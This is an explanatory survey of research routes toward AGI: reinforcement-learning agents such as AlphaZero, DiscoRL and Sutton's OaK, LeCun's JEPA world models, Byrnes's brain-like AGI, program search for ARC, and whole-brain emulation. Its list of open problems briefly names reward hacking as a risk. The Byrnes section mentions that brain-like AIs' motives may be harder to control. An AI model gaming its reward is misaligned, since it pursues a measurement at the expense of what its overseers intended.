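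A famous example of this is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the human commentators but later proved key to winning. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) notes that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs-down, and training on their ratings would have made it less likely.

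The agents in the essay would also learn over months or years instead of one conversation at a time, and would operate instruments and software directly. For a goal like "improve my fitness", a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward and adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton think this would let a little human feedback guide a lot of independent learning, though critics doubt it would be safe.

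### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, which is whatever it knows about its situation. It chooses an action Aₜ, and the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

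Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, delaying a reward by 100 steps reduces its weight to 37%, and delaying it by 1,000 steps reduces it to about 0.004%. An agent that makes many decisions a second therefore needs a γ extremely close to 1 to give rewards a week away any meaningful weight.

The value function gives the average return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy:

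v_π(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s].

The agent doesn't know these values, so it keeps an estimate V for each state and corrects the estimates as it goes. The temporal-difference (TD) update, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, is

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)].

The part in brackets, called the TD error, is how much better or worse things look after one step than the agent expected. The step size α determines how far the estimate moves. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor goes from room A to room B and then through an exit that gives a reward of 1. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the estimates for both rooms start at zero.

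| After run | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only room B gains value, because the agent gets its reward on leaving B. On the second, the agent steps from A into B, which it now values at 0.5, so the error for A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and V(A) rises by half of that. The agent makes this update before it reaches the exit. Over many runs, information about the reward spreads backwards to the decisions that led to it.

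The same error can improve the policy, because a positive error means an action turned out better than expected. The RL method for language models described earlier compares each attempt with the average of its group. With a value function, an agent can compare results with expectations at every step of a single attempt, which matters when attempts last for weeks.

### AlphaZero: from random play to superhuman play

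AlphaZero is the strongest demonstration that an agent can become superhuman without learning from human examples. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. They gave it the rules of each game and a network with random weights, but no records of human games.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each legal move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. Before every move, AlphaZero also searches ahead. It runs hundreds of simulations, each of which follows a line of play into the future. At every position along the line, it picks the move with the highest value of

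Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of that move in the simulations so far, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c sets how much to explore. The search tries moves the network rates highly early on, but a move's bonus shrinks as its n grows, so the search later spends most of its time on the moves that keep scoring well.

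Search usually produces better moves than the network's first guess, so the program trains the network to match the search. If the network gives move X a probability of 60% and move Y 40%, but 600 of 800 simulations choose Y, training shifts the network's probability for Y toward 75%. When the game ends, training also moves v for every position toward the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The improved network makes the next search better, and the program repeats this over millions of games.

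At first, the moves and the values are nonsense. But some random games end in a win, so the network learns to recognize positions just before the end, then the positions that lead to those, much as value spread from room B to room A. Self-play also helps with the problem that kept the random network from learning to multiply, because whenever a game has a winner, one side gets a positive reward, however badly both sides played.

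AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in total, playing 44 million games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat leading programs at shogi and Go. The short training time depended on 5,000 specialized chips generating games in parallel. A later system, MuZero, mastered many games without being given the rules, by learning its own model of what would happen after each move.

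Board games suit this method unusually well because the simulator is exact and fast, the result is unambiguous, and each player can see the whole board. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind didn't progress from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They think today's language-capable agents, which can already use computers and tools, make that progress possible.

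### DiscoRL: a learning rule discovered by machine

People designed the algorithm AlphaZero used to teach itself chess. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated much of that design work. They called the result DiscoRL.

Each agent in the experiment had a policy and made a set of extra predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. A second network, the meta-network, took in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and produced targets. The agent then moved its policy and predictions toward those targets instead of applying a rule such as the TD update, as an ordinary agent would. After several updates, the researchers measured the agents' rewards and trained the meta-network to produce targets that increased them.

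The version of the rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat all existing learning rules on that benchmark. It also outperformed several leading methods on games it hadn't encountered during discovery. When the researchers discovered the rule on a more varied set of 103 environments, it became stronger and more general. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, because a machine with enough computation improved on rules that researchers had spent decades refining.

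People still chose the environments, the networks and the general form of an update, and they kept a conventional value function in each agent. DiscoRL also found its rule by running many agents through games that a computer can restart at will. This doesn't show that the same method would find a good rule for the kind of agent Sutton wants, a single one with one long life.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

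OaK (Options and Knowledge) is Sutton's outline for a general agent that learns throughout its life. It is part of the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research program from 2022. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of one of Sutton's talks, all of OaK's parts learn continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps building new abstractions in five stages.

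The robot begins with features, which are signals it computes from its raw input. One feature might respond whenever a door is open. The robot keeps this feature because it proves useful, without anyone telling it about doors.

Next, the agent sets itself the subproblem of turning the signal on without giving up too much ordinary reward. If lost reward didn't count, a robot that broke down every door would also succeed.

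The robot uses trial and error to learn an option that solves the subproblem. According to galtay's notes on OaK, an option consists of a policy for how to behave and a condition for when to stop. Here, the policy is to move the arm to the handle and pull, and the stopping condition is that the door has opened.

The robot then learns a model of the option, which predicts where it will be when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it plans with these models. Its estimate of the value of option o in state s is

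Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + E[γᵏV(s′)],

where r is the discounted reward along the way, k is the number of steps the option takes and s′ is the state in which it ends. If opening the door costs 1 unit of reward, takes 10 steps and leads to a room worth 8, then with γ = 0.99 the option is worth −1 + 0.904 × 8, or about 6.2. The robot opens the door if its other options are worth less. It can compare whole routes through a building this way without predicting every movement of its motors. The results of planning should then show which features were worth keeping and which new ones to try.

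| Part of OaK | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Deep networks learn useful features, and some methods keep adding new ones | A reliable way to build more and more abstract features for life |
| Subproblems | Mathematical formulations and small demonstrations | A way to choose good subproblems in a rich world |
| Options | A theory dating from the 1990s, with learned options in limited settings | Large collections of options that an agent discovers and maintains by itself |
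| Option models | Methods that work on small problems | Accurate models of long actions in a complex world |
| Planning | Excellent results with exact rules, and good ones with MuZero's learned model | Planning with abstractions the agent discovered |

Sutton told Sequoia that no agent in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models with "self-discovered abstractions". That version is much easier to defend, because MuZero looks ahead one move at a time.

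Sutton considers the second step of the Alberta Plan, continual deep learning, almost the most important because it makes the later steps possible. Updating an ordinary network on one new example at a time can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". Half of the proposed cure is to give each weight its own step size, so that most weights would barely change when the agent met something new, while a few would change quickly.

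In 1992, Sutton published IDBD, a method that learns a step size for each weight. It stores the step size of weight i as αᵢ = e^βᵢ and adjusts βᵢ during learning, so raising βᵢ by 0.1 makes the step about 10.5% larger. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) explains that the step size grows when a weight keeps moving in the same direction, a sign that its steps are too small, and shrinks when the weight moves back and forth. In a test where only some weights needed to change, IDBD learned to keep large steps only for the weights that needed to change.

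However, the method has its own settings to tune. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) points out that someone still has to choose how fast the step sizes change. The step sizes can also grow out of control, and Sutton's original remedy was to impose limits, which someone also has to choose.

The other half of the solution is to keep creating features. A network starts with random features, but backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to change each weight, gradually reduces their variety, and a network trained for long enough can lose some of its ability to learn. Continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding units with new random weights and lets training determine which are useful. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch with these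 methods, rather than apply them to an existing one, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

### Synthetic data and the self-driving car

When Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, suggested that language model developers could make up for the shortage of human text by generating more data, Sutton called this "a big mistake". Javed objected that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang replied that developers could use the model's own loss to decide. Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. To generate data for teaching a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, a company first needs experts who understand echolocation well enough to simulate it, whereas a drone that learned from experience could work out how to do it in flight.

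Sutton objects that a program written by people produces a small world, and the real world is far more complicated. No simulator can reproduce the wear in a particular robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

Huang then offered self-driving cars as a counterexample. As Huang understood it, several newer companies train their cars mostly in simulation, adjust them for real roads, and get good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers build those simulators, discover where they differ from the road, and fix them. Javed said agents should learn from simulators too, but from ones they build and correct themselves. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on a real road.

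This reply is a larger concession than Sutton's first answer suggested. If simulation works for driving, synthetic data can be useful, and the remaining objection is that producing it for every task takes too much human work. That objection is reasonable, but it weakens as coding agents take over more of the engineers' work. AlphaZero's games and AlphaProof's hundred million proofs were also synthetic data. They were trustworthy because they could be checked against exact rules, which most real-world tasks lack.

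### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. One of the six "cofounders" is Oh, who led the DiscoRL work and will run reinforcement learning at the company.

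Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience. It would learn "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitating anyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable Intelligence will run on Google Cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

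Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton agrees with Keen about reinforcement learning but thinks current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas more than tweaks. The lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying old data, and its "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts (*AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, BetaKit, 2026). In November, Javed announced that Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners had led an investment of an undisclosed amount (*Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment*, BetaKit, 2026).

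Javed concedes that current technology can't run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, since just holding the parameters in memory would probably take more. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this with Moore's law: if efficiency doubles every 18 months, a task that takes 2,000 watts today will take 20 in ten years. That supports only the ten-year end of Javed's estimate, because efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years. It also assumes an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today, which nobody has built.

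Ineffable and Oak Lab are both RL-first, and Sequoia has invested in both, but they differ on budget, training environment and the use of human knowledge. Ineffable is starting with a huge budget and a constructed world, while Oak Lab plans to stay small and its founders think any constructed world is too simple. Ineffable also intends to do without human knowledge, whereas Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed has no objection to pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. An Oak Lab agent could therefore be pretrained on everything people have written and still meet its founders' standard. Such an agent would be close to a language model that could keep learning, so the RL-first and language-model-first routes might converge on the same kind of system.

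Oak Lab's public results concern the components of such an agent. The lab has compared its NetworkIDBD algorithm, which deals with step sizes, with ordinary gradient descent. Even if the algorithm proved much better, most of OaK would still need to be built.

### What the route still has to solve

For RL-first agents to reach AGI, their builders need answers to several problems:

- An agent that starts from nothing needs a first reward, and most work has no opponent to provide one through self-play.
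- The agent needs somewhere to learn. A simulator may be too simple, and the real world is slow. At an hour per game, one chessboard would need about 5,000 years for AlphaZero's 44 million games.
- Someone has to choose the reward. Heart rate is easy to measure, but the quality of a research plan isn't, and reward hacking is a risk with both.
- The agent has to learn from a single stream of experience for years without overwriting what it knows or losing the ability to learn.
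- It has to discover useful abstractions. A robot could pose itself endless subproblems, and practicing the wrong ones would use up its time.
- Its world model has to stay accurate over long plans, where small errors add up. Options reduce the number of predictions in a plan but make each one harder.
- It has to learn human language and culture at some point. An agent without human data might invent a language, but it wouldn't be English, and much of the cognitive work in definitions of AGI consists of reading and writing for people.
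- Its builders have to keep their funding while language models improve. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better and thinks the big labs are too committed to their products to accept that.

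## The moonshots: world models, brain-like learning, program search and brain emulation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with Sutton that human text isn't enough to get a machine to general intelligence. But LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, with sparing use of reward. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with predicting raw data as the cake itself, learning from human labels as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Reinforcement learning is the smallest part because a single reward contains far less information than a video of what happened.

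### World models that predict in an abstract space

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on this idea at a startup, AMI Labs. He considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun often points out how much a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. This is a good argument that video could supply a lot of data, but a weaker argument that a mind needs it. Most of those bytes add nothing new, because one moment of vision looks almost exactly like the next, and children who are born blind still grow up to reason well.

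A 2024 experiment adds support to LeCun's complaint about text. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. It produced sensible routes but did badly when they asked for detours, according to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of world models. The Othello model described earlier did better, since it built a usable picture of the board from lists of moves. Both models learned from one narrow kind of data, so we can't infer much from either result about how well a frontier model understands space.

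The same overview quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. LeCun uses the term more narrowly, for the part of a system that makes predictions.

#### Why it predicts representations

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. Its encoder turns an image or a piece of video into a representation, a list of numbers that describes the scene. Its predictor estimates the representation of a missing or future piece from the pieces it has.

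Suppose a video shows a ball rolling across a lawn. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass, which nobody can do, and its errors about the grass can outweigh its errors about the ball. A JEPA can leave out the grass and still represent the ball. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives this as the main advantage over models that generate video. But a planner can't use anything the encoder has left out.

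Because the encoder can leave things out, it can also fail in a way called collapse. If it outputs the same numbers for every image, the predictor's error falls to zero, although the system has learned nothing. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way because it can't change the pixels it has to predict.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by taking its targets from a second encoder, whose weights w̄ slowly follow the weights w of the first:

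w̄ ← m·w̄ + (1 − m)·w.

If m were 0.999, the second encoder would take about 700 steps to move halfway toward a change in the first. Training never adjusts the second encoder directly to make its output easier to predict. This usually works, but researchers don't fully understand why, and *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this kind of training brittle.

Their alternative is to penalize collapse directly. Each image's representation is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the penalty grows as the cloud of points departs from a bell-shaped spread that is the same in every direction. Checking the cloud's shape directly is hard, so the method projects it onto many random lines and tests whether the points along each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts all the points in one place and fails every test. Balestriero and LeCun also prove, under certain assumptions,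 that this shape gives the lowest average error on later tasks that are not known in advance. A simple classifier using representations from one of their large models correctly identified 79% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used the same penalty to train a small world model directly from pixels. The model has 15 million weights, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. They tested it only on simple tasks, such as pushing a block into position on a screen.

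Das and Chaudhari (2026) challenged the theory in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They found that the penalty doesn't produce the round cloud it was designed to produce. They also argue that a round cloud is the wrong target, because learning to predict ties the length of a representation to its direction, while in a round bell-shaped cloud the two are independent. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Researchers can now prevent collapse with much simpler methods than they could a few years ago, but they still disagree about what a good representation should look like.

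#### Planning by minimizing a cost

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it. They trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including its failures. This predictor also receives the arm's position and a proposed action, so it can estimate what the action would change.

To give the robot a task, someone shows it a photograph of the finished result. The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimize

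C = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here z is the representation of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and z_g is the representation of the photograph. P is the predictor's estimate of the representation after the actions. The bars mean that the planner adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and goal representations, which are both lists of numbers. If the prediction were (0.2, 0.9) and the goal (0.5, 0.7), the total would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

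In one set of tests, the planner drew 800 random actions, kept the ones with the lowest cost, drew new ones close to those, and did this ten times. The arm then made the move, the camera took a new picture, and the planner started again. Replanning after each move corrects many small errors. In one example, the right move was about 10 centimeters, but the cost was lowest at about five. A planner that always covered half the remaining distance would still get within a centimeter in four moves.

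Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

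The robot did better at moving a box than at grasping one, which seems odd because moving it includes grasping it. The two extra photographs of intermediate stages that the planner had in the pick-and-place tasks may explain some of the difference. With 20 trials, luck could also have had a large effect.

A comparison with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, and the robot failed every pick-and-place trial. Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities. Cosmos had never been used for this kind of planning, so a team that specialized in Cosmos might get better results.

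V-JEPA 2 also had serious limitations. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. Prediction errors add up over a long plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. Photographs are also a poor way to express most goals, because an outcome such as a successful research program can't be photographed before it happens.

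#### Scaling up, and AMI Labs

In October 2026 researchers at Meta tested whether larger world models would help. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of video with recorded actions. They found that the prediction error L falls with training computation C as

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C).

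The law resembles the one for language models, but its exponent changes as computation grows. Zholus and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 2 billion weights, and it predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights well. New abilities appeared in a consistent order. Models could reach a position after about 10²⁰ training operations, carry an object after 3 × 10²⁰, avoid an obstacle after 10²¹ and push an object toward a target after 10²².

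On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. A model with half as many weights scored 60%, 30% and 21%. The largest model's pick-and-place rate is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but its planner had only one photograph, of the final result, so it had to generate the intermediate stages.

The scaling law also shows that this recipe has little left to gain from more computation. For video of real robots, the estimate of E, the error that no amount of computation would remove, is 0.218. With the other published constants, the formula gives an avoidable error of roughly 0.04 at 10²¹ operations but only about 0.005 at 10²³, which is slightly more computation than the largest training run used. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to saturation with the current data and training. However, E itself fell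 when they trained the models on sharper images and to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

Improving a world model's design may help more than making it bigger. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model that divides the scene into objects before predicting what will happen to them. The model completed 86.1% of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 only Slot-JEPA's new predictor raised its score to 58.3%.

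Other researchers are combining world models with language models. In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a vision-language model processes the instructions and a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder represents the state of the world, so the robot can take its goal from a sentence. This is a practical solution to the problem with photographs, but it brings back the pretrained language model that LeCun wanted to do without.

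AMI Labs has $1.03 billion to improve on these results, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun is its executive chairman, and Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, leads its work on world models. In September Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss its products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. The company and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

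To reach AGI, AMI Labs would have to get from moving a cup to planning months of work. In 2022, LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A low level might predict how a hand will move in the next second, while a high level predicts that a taxi will reach the airport in an hour. Sutton's options serve much the same purpose. Neither camp has shown a system that discovers many such levels by itself.

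### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the missing ingredient for AGI is the learning algorithm in the human cortex, and hopes that nobody finds it before we know how to make the resulting AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, although some algorithm must be able to, since people can.

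#### A learner and a steering system

Byrnes's earlier writing divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns to predict what the person will see, hear and feel, and to come up with ideas and plans. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved circuits for things like pain, hunger and the wish for company. These circuits produce the rewards that steer learning in the larger system.

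Suppose a toddler sees a biscuit on a high shelf and thinks of climbing up to it. Circuits that have learned about shelves from experience estimate how the steering system would react to this plan, and if they predict a sweet taste, the toddler starts to climb. If the toddler falls, the pain changes the estimates and makes the next thought of climbing less attractive.

This is broadly reinforcement learning with a world model, and Sutton would recognize most of it. It counts as a moonshot because nobody knows what algorithm the largest part uses. Byrnes writes that dozens of conflicting theories try to explain what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are still toys.

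#### Why it might be simple

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells, which suggests to Byrnes that the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Experiments by Mriganka Sur and colleagues support this. They rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed responses much like those of the visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see.

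Byrnes also points out that the design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, and little of it has changed since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

A short description can still take a very long time to find, and 750 megabytes is much longer than the code that trains a language model. The ferret experiment shows that a piece of cortex can adapt to a new kind of input. It doesn't show that one simple algorithm explains all of human thought, but it does make it less likely that evolution had to design every ability separately.

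Children also seem to do more than imitate. When deaf children in Nicaragua came together in schools without a shared language, they created a new one with its own grammar. Byrnes contrasts this with a language model, which wouldn't produce grammar if its training text had none.

#### Why a small team could find it

Byrnes guesses that the algorithm would need only a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models of 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if we start from GPT-4. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which thousands of groups could afford, would finish that in about 23 days at full speed, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

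Byrnes also thinks most of the work comes before anyone notices. A language model can imitate human experts early on, whereas a brain-like system has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed little extra work to get from skilled human play to superhuman play. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would be similar, and might go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence with only 0 to 30 person-years of research. If the researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

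A commenter on the post disputes this, arguing that the main ideas behind language models would also fit in a 30-page guide but took years to develop. In the commenter's view, the brain's algorithm would probably work first in an inefficient form on a huge cluster, and its developers could combine it with language models or train it on human examples to get useful results sooner. Progress would then be more gradual, and people would see it coming.

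The commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to clearly superhuman play at Go takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. That would slow down a lab that was already using its largest cluster. But if Byrnes is right about computation, the lab would be starting from ten chips, and 300 times that is 3,000, fewer than many companies already have. The argument therefore depends largely on how efficient the first working version is.

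When people ask why nobody has found the algorithm yet, Byrnes answers that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. He cites wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, which cleared up decades of confusion with a simple framework. He expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way ordinary research tools do. OpenAI's automated research intern already does more than that, although people still set its priorities.

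Nobody has a working brain-like AGI to test. The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that Jeff Hawkins started, is one of the groups trying to build software on principles from the cortex. *Shots on Goal* explains that Hawkins thinks the cortex contains many small models of the same object, which vote on what it is. The project's system, Monty, learns the shapes of household objects by moving a sensor over them, and researchers have tested it on a standard set of 77 objects. It learns quickly from few examples, but recognizing objects is far simpler than the work an AGI would need to do, such as running a company. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects the motives of AIs built on it to be much harder to control than those of a language model.

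### Program search and neurosymbolic systems

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, a definition that led to the ARC-AGI tests. He thinks neural networks are good at intuition but poor at reasoning exactly about something new. He proposes that an AI write a short program for each new problem, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs are called neurosymbolic.

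An advantage of programs is that they either follow a rule or don't. If three example grids are turned into their mirror images, the program "flip the grid" will also work on a fourth grid of any size and color. A network trained on only those three examples would probably pick up accidental details. People can also read the program and check it.

Finding the right program is difficult. With 50 basic operations, there are 125,000 programs three steps long, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in an eighth of a second. There are about 10¹⁷ programs ten steps long, which would take the same computer about 3,100 years. Chollet wants the network to supply the intuition that makes this search manageable, much as AlphaZero's network guides its search toward promising moves.

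*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how far program search can get without a neural network. Its system, AlexNot, solves ARC puzzles by looking for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning the program and a list of its mistakes together take the least space.

Suppose the examples contain a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colors. Listing every cell takes about 332 bits. If the rule "flip the grid" takes 20 bits and makes no mistakes, its total is 20 bits. A simpler rule might take 15 bits but get five cells wrong. Each correction needs about 10 bits to give the cell's position and color, so that rule's total is about 65 bits, and the search should choose the flip. A program that stored the examples would also make no mistakes, but its length would put its total well above 20 bits.

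AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of candidate programs and makes new ones from those that do well. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search toward likely ideas, such as movement, counting or sameness. The search produces many possible answers and a rough probability for each.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035, so running it on a contest's 240 hidden puzzles would cost less than a cent. Case and Danger compare this with the top three systems in the 2025 ARC contest, which had similar scores but cost more than 5,000 times as much to run. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because those systems had to solve hidden puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones during development.

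Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24% on a different set of hidden puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole difference to AlexNot. Still, AlexNot uses so little compute that it is worth adding if it solves even a few puzzles that NVARC misses.

A second version, AlexNot-ODE, searches for equations that describe how something changes over time. It used small amounts of noisy data to rediscover known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This search has an advantage over a network that only predicts the next measurement, because it produces an equation that a scientist can use elsewhere.

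Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for hybrids, and its score supports that modest claim. They don't recommend going back to AI without neural networks. The best language models solve far more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than AlexNot, though at a much higher cost per puzzle.

The main obstacle to a general version is that someone has to choose the building blocks. ARC puzzles draw on a small set of basic concepts and use clean grids of colored squares. A program that plans a drug trial needs concepts like "patient" and "side effect", and it has to find them in messy documents. DreamCoder, a 2021 system that *Shots on Goal* discusses, dealt with part of this by saving useful pieces of its solutions as new operations. If each new operation replaces ten steps, a 30-step program shrinks to three. But adding operations also gives the search more choices at every step.

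Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, started a company called Ndea in 2025 to pursue program search guided by deep learning. Coding agents are a strong competitor, because a language model that writes and tests a program for every new problem comes close to Chollet's design. If such agents turn out to be enough, Chollet would have been right about the need for programs, but the LLM-first route would still have reached AGI.

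### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain without first working out how it thinks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the steps in a 2008 roadmap. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would then follow each nerve fiber from slice to slice and mark the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. This would produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, a computer would simulate all the neurons and connect them to a real or simulated body.

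Researchers have completed the diagram for small brains and tiny samples of large ones.

| Brain or sample | Cells | Synapses | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | About 7,000 | Complete in 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly brain | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million | Complete in 2024 |
| Cubic millimeter of mouse cortex | About 200,000 cells | About 520 million | Published in 2025, with much proofreading left |
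| Cubic millimeter of human cortex | About 57,000 cells | About 150 million | Published in 2024, with much proofreading left |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion neurons | About 100 trillion | None |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The images of the human sample took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so imaging it the same way would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes, and a single one can attach a whole branch to the wrong neuron.

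Computing power is less of an obstacle if simple models of neurons are good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if each simulated neuron only added up its inputs and fired. The fastest supercomputers can already do that. They estimated 10²² operations a second if the simulation also had to include the detailed electrical behavior within each cell.

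Nobody knows what level of detail a brain emulation needs. A wiring diagram shows where two neurons connect, but gives only indirect clues to how strong the connection is, how chemicals such as dopamine change it, or how it changes when the animal learns. Biologists have had the roundworm's full wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't simulate everything the worm does.

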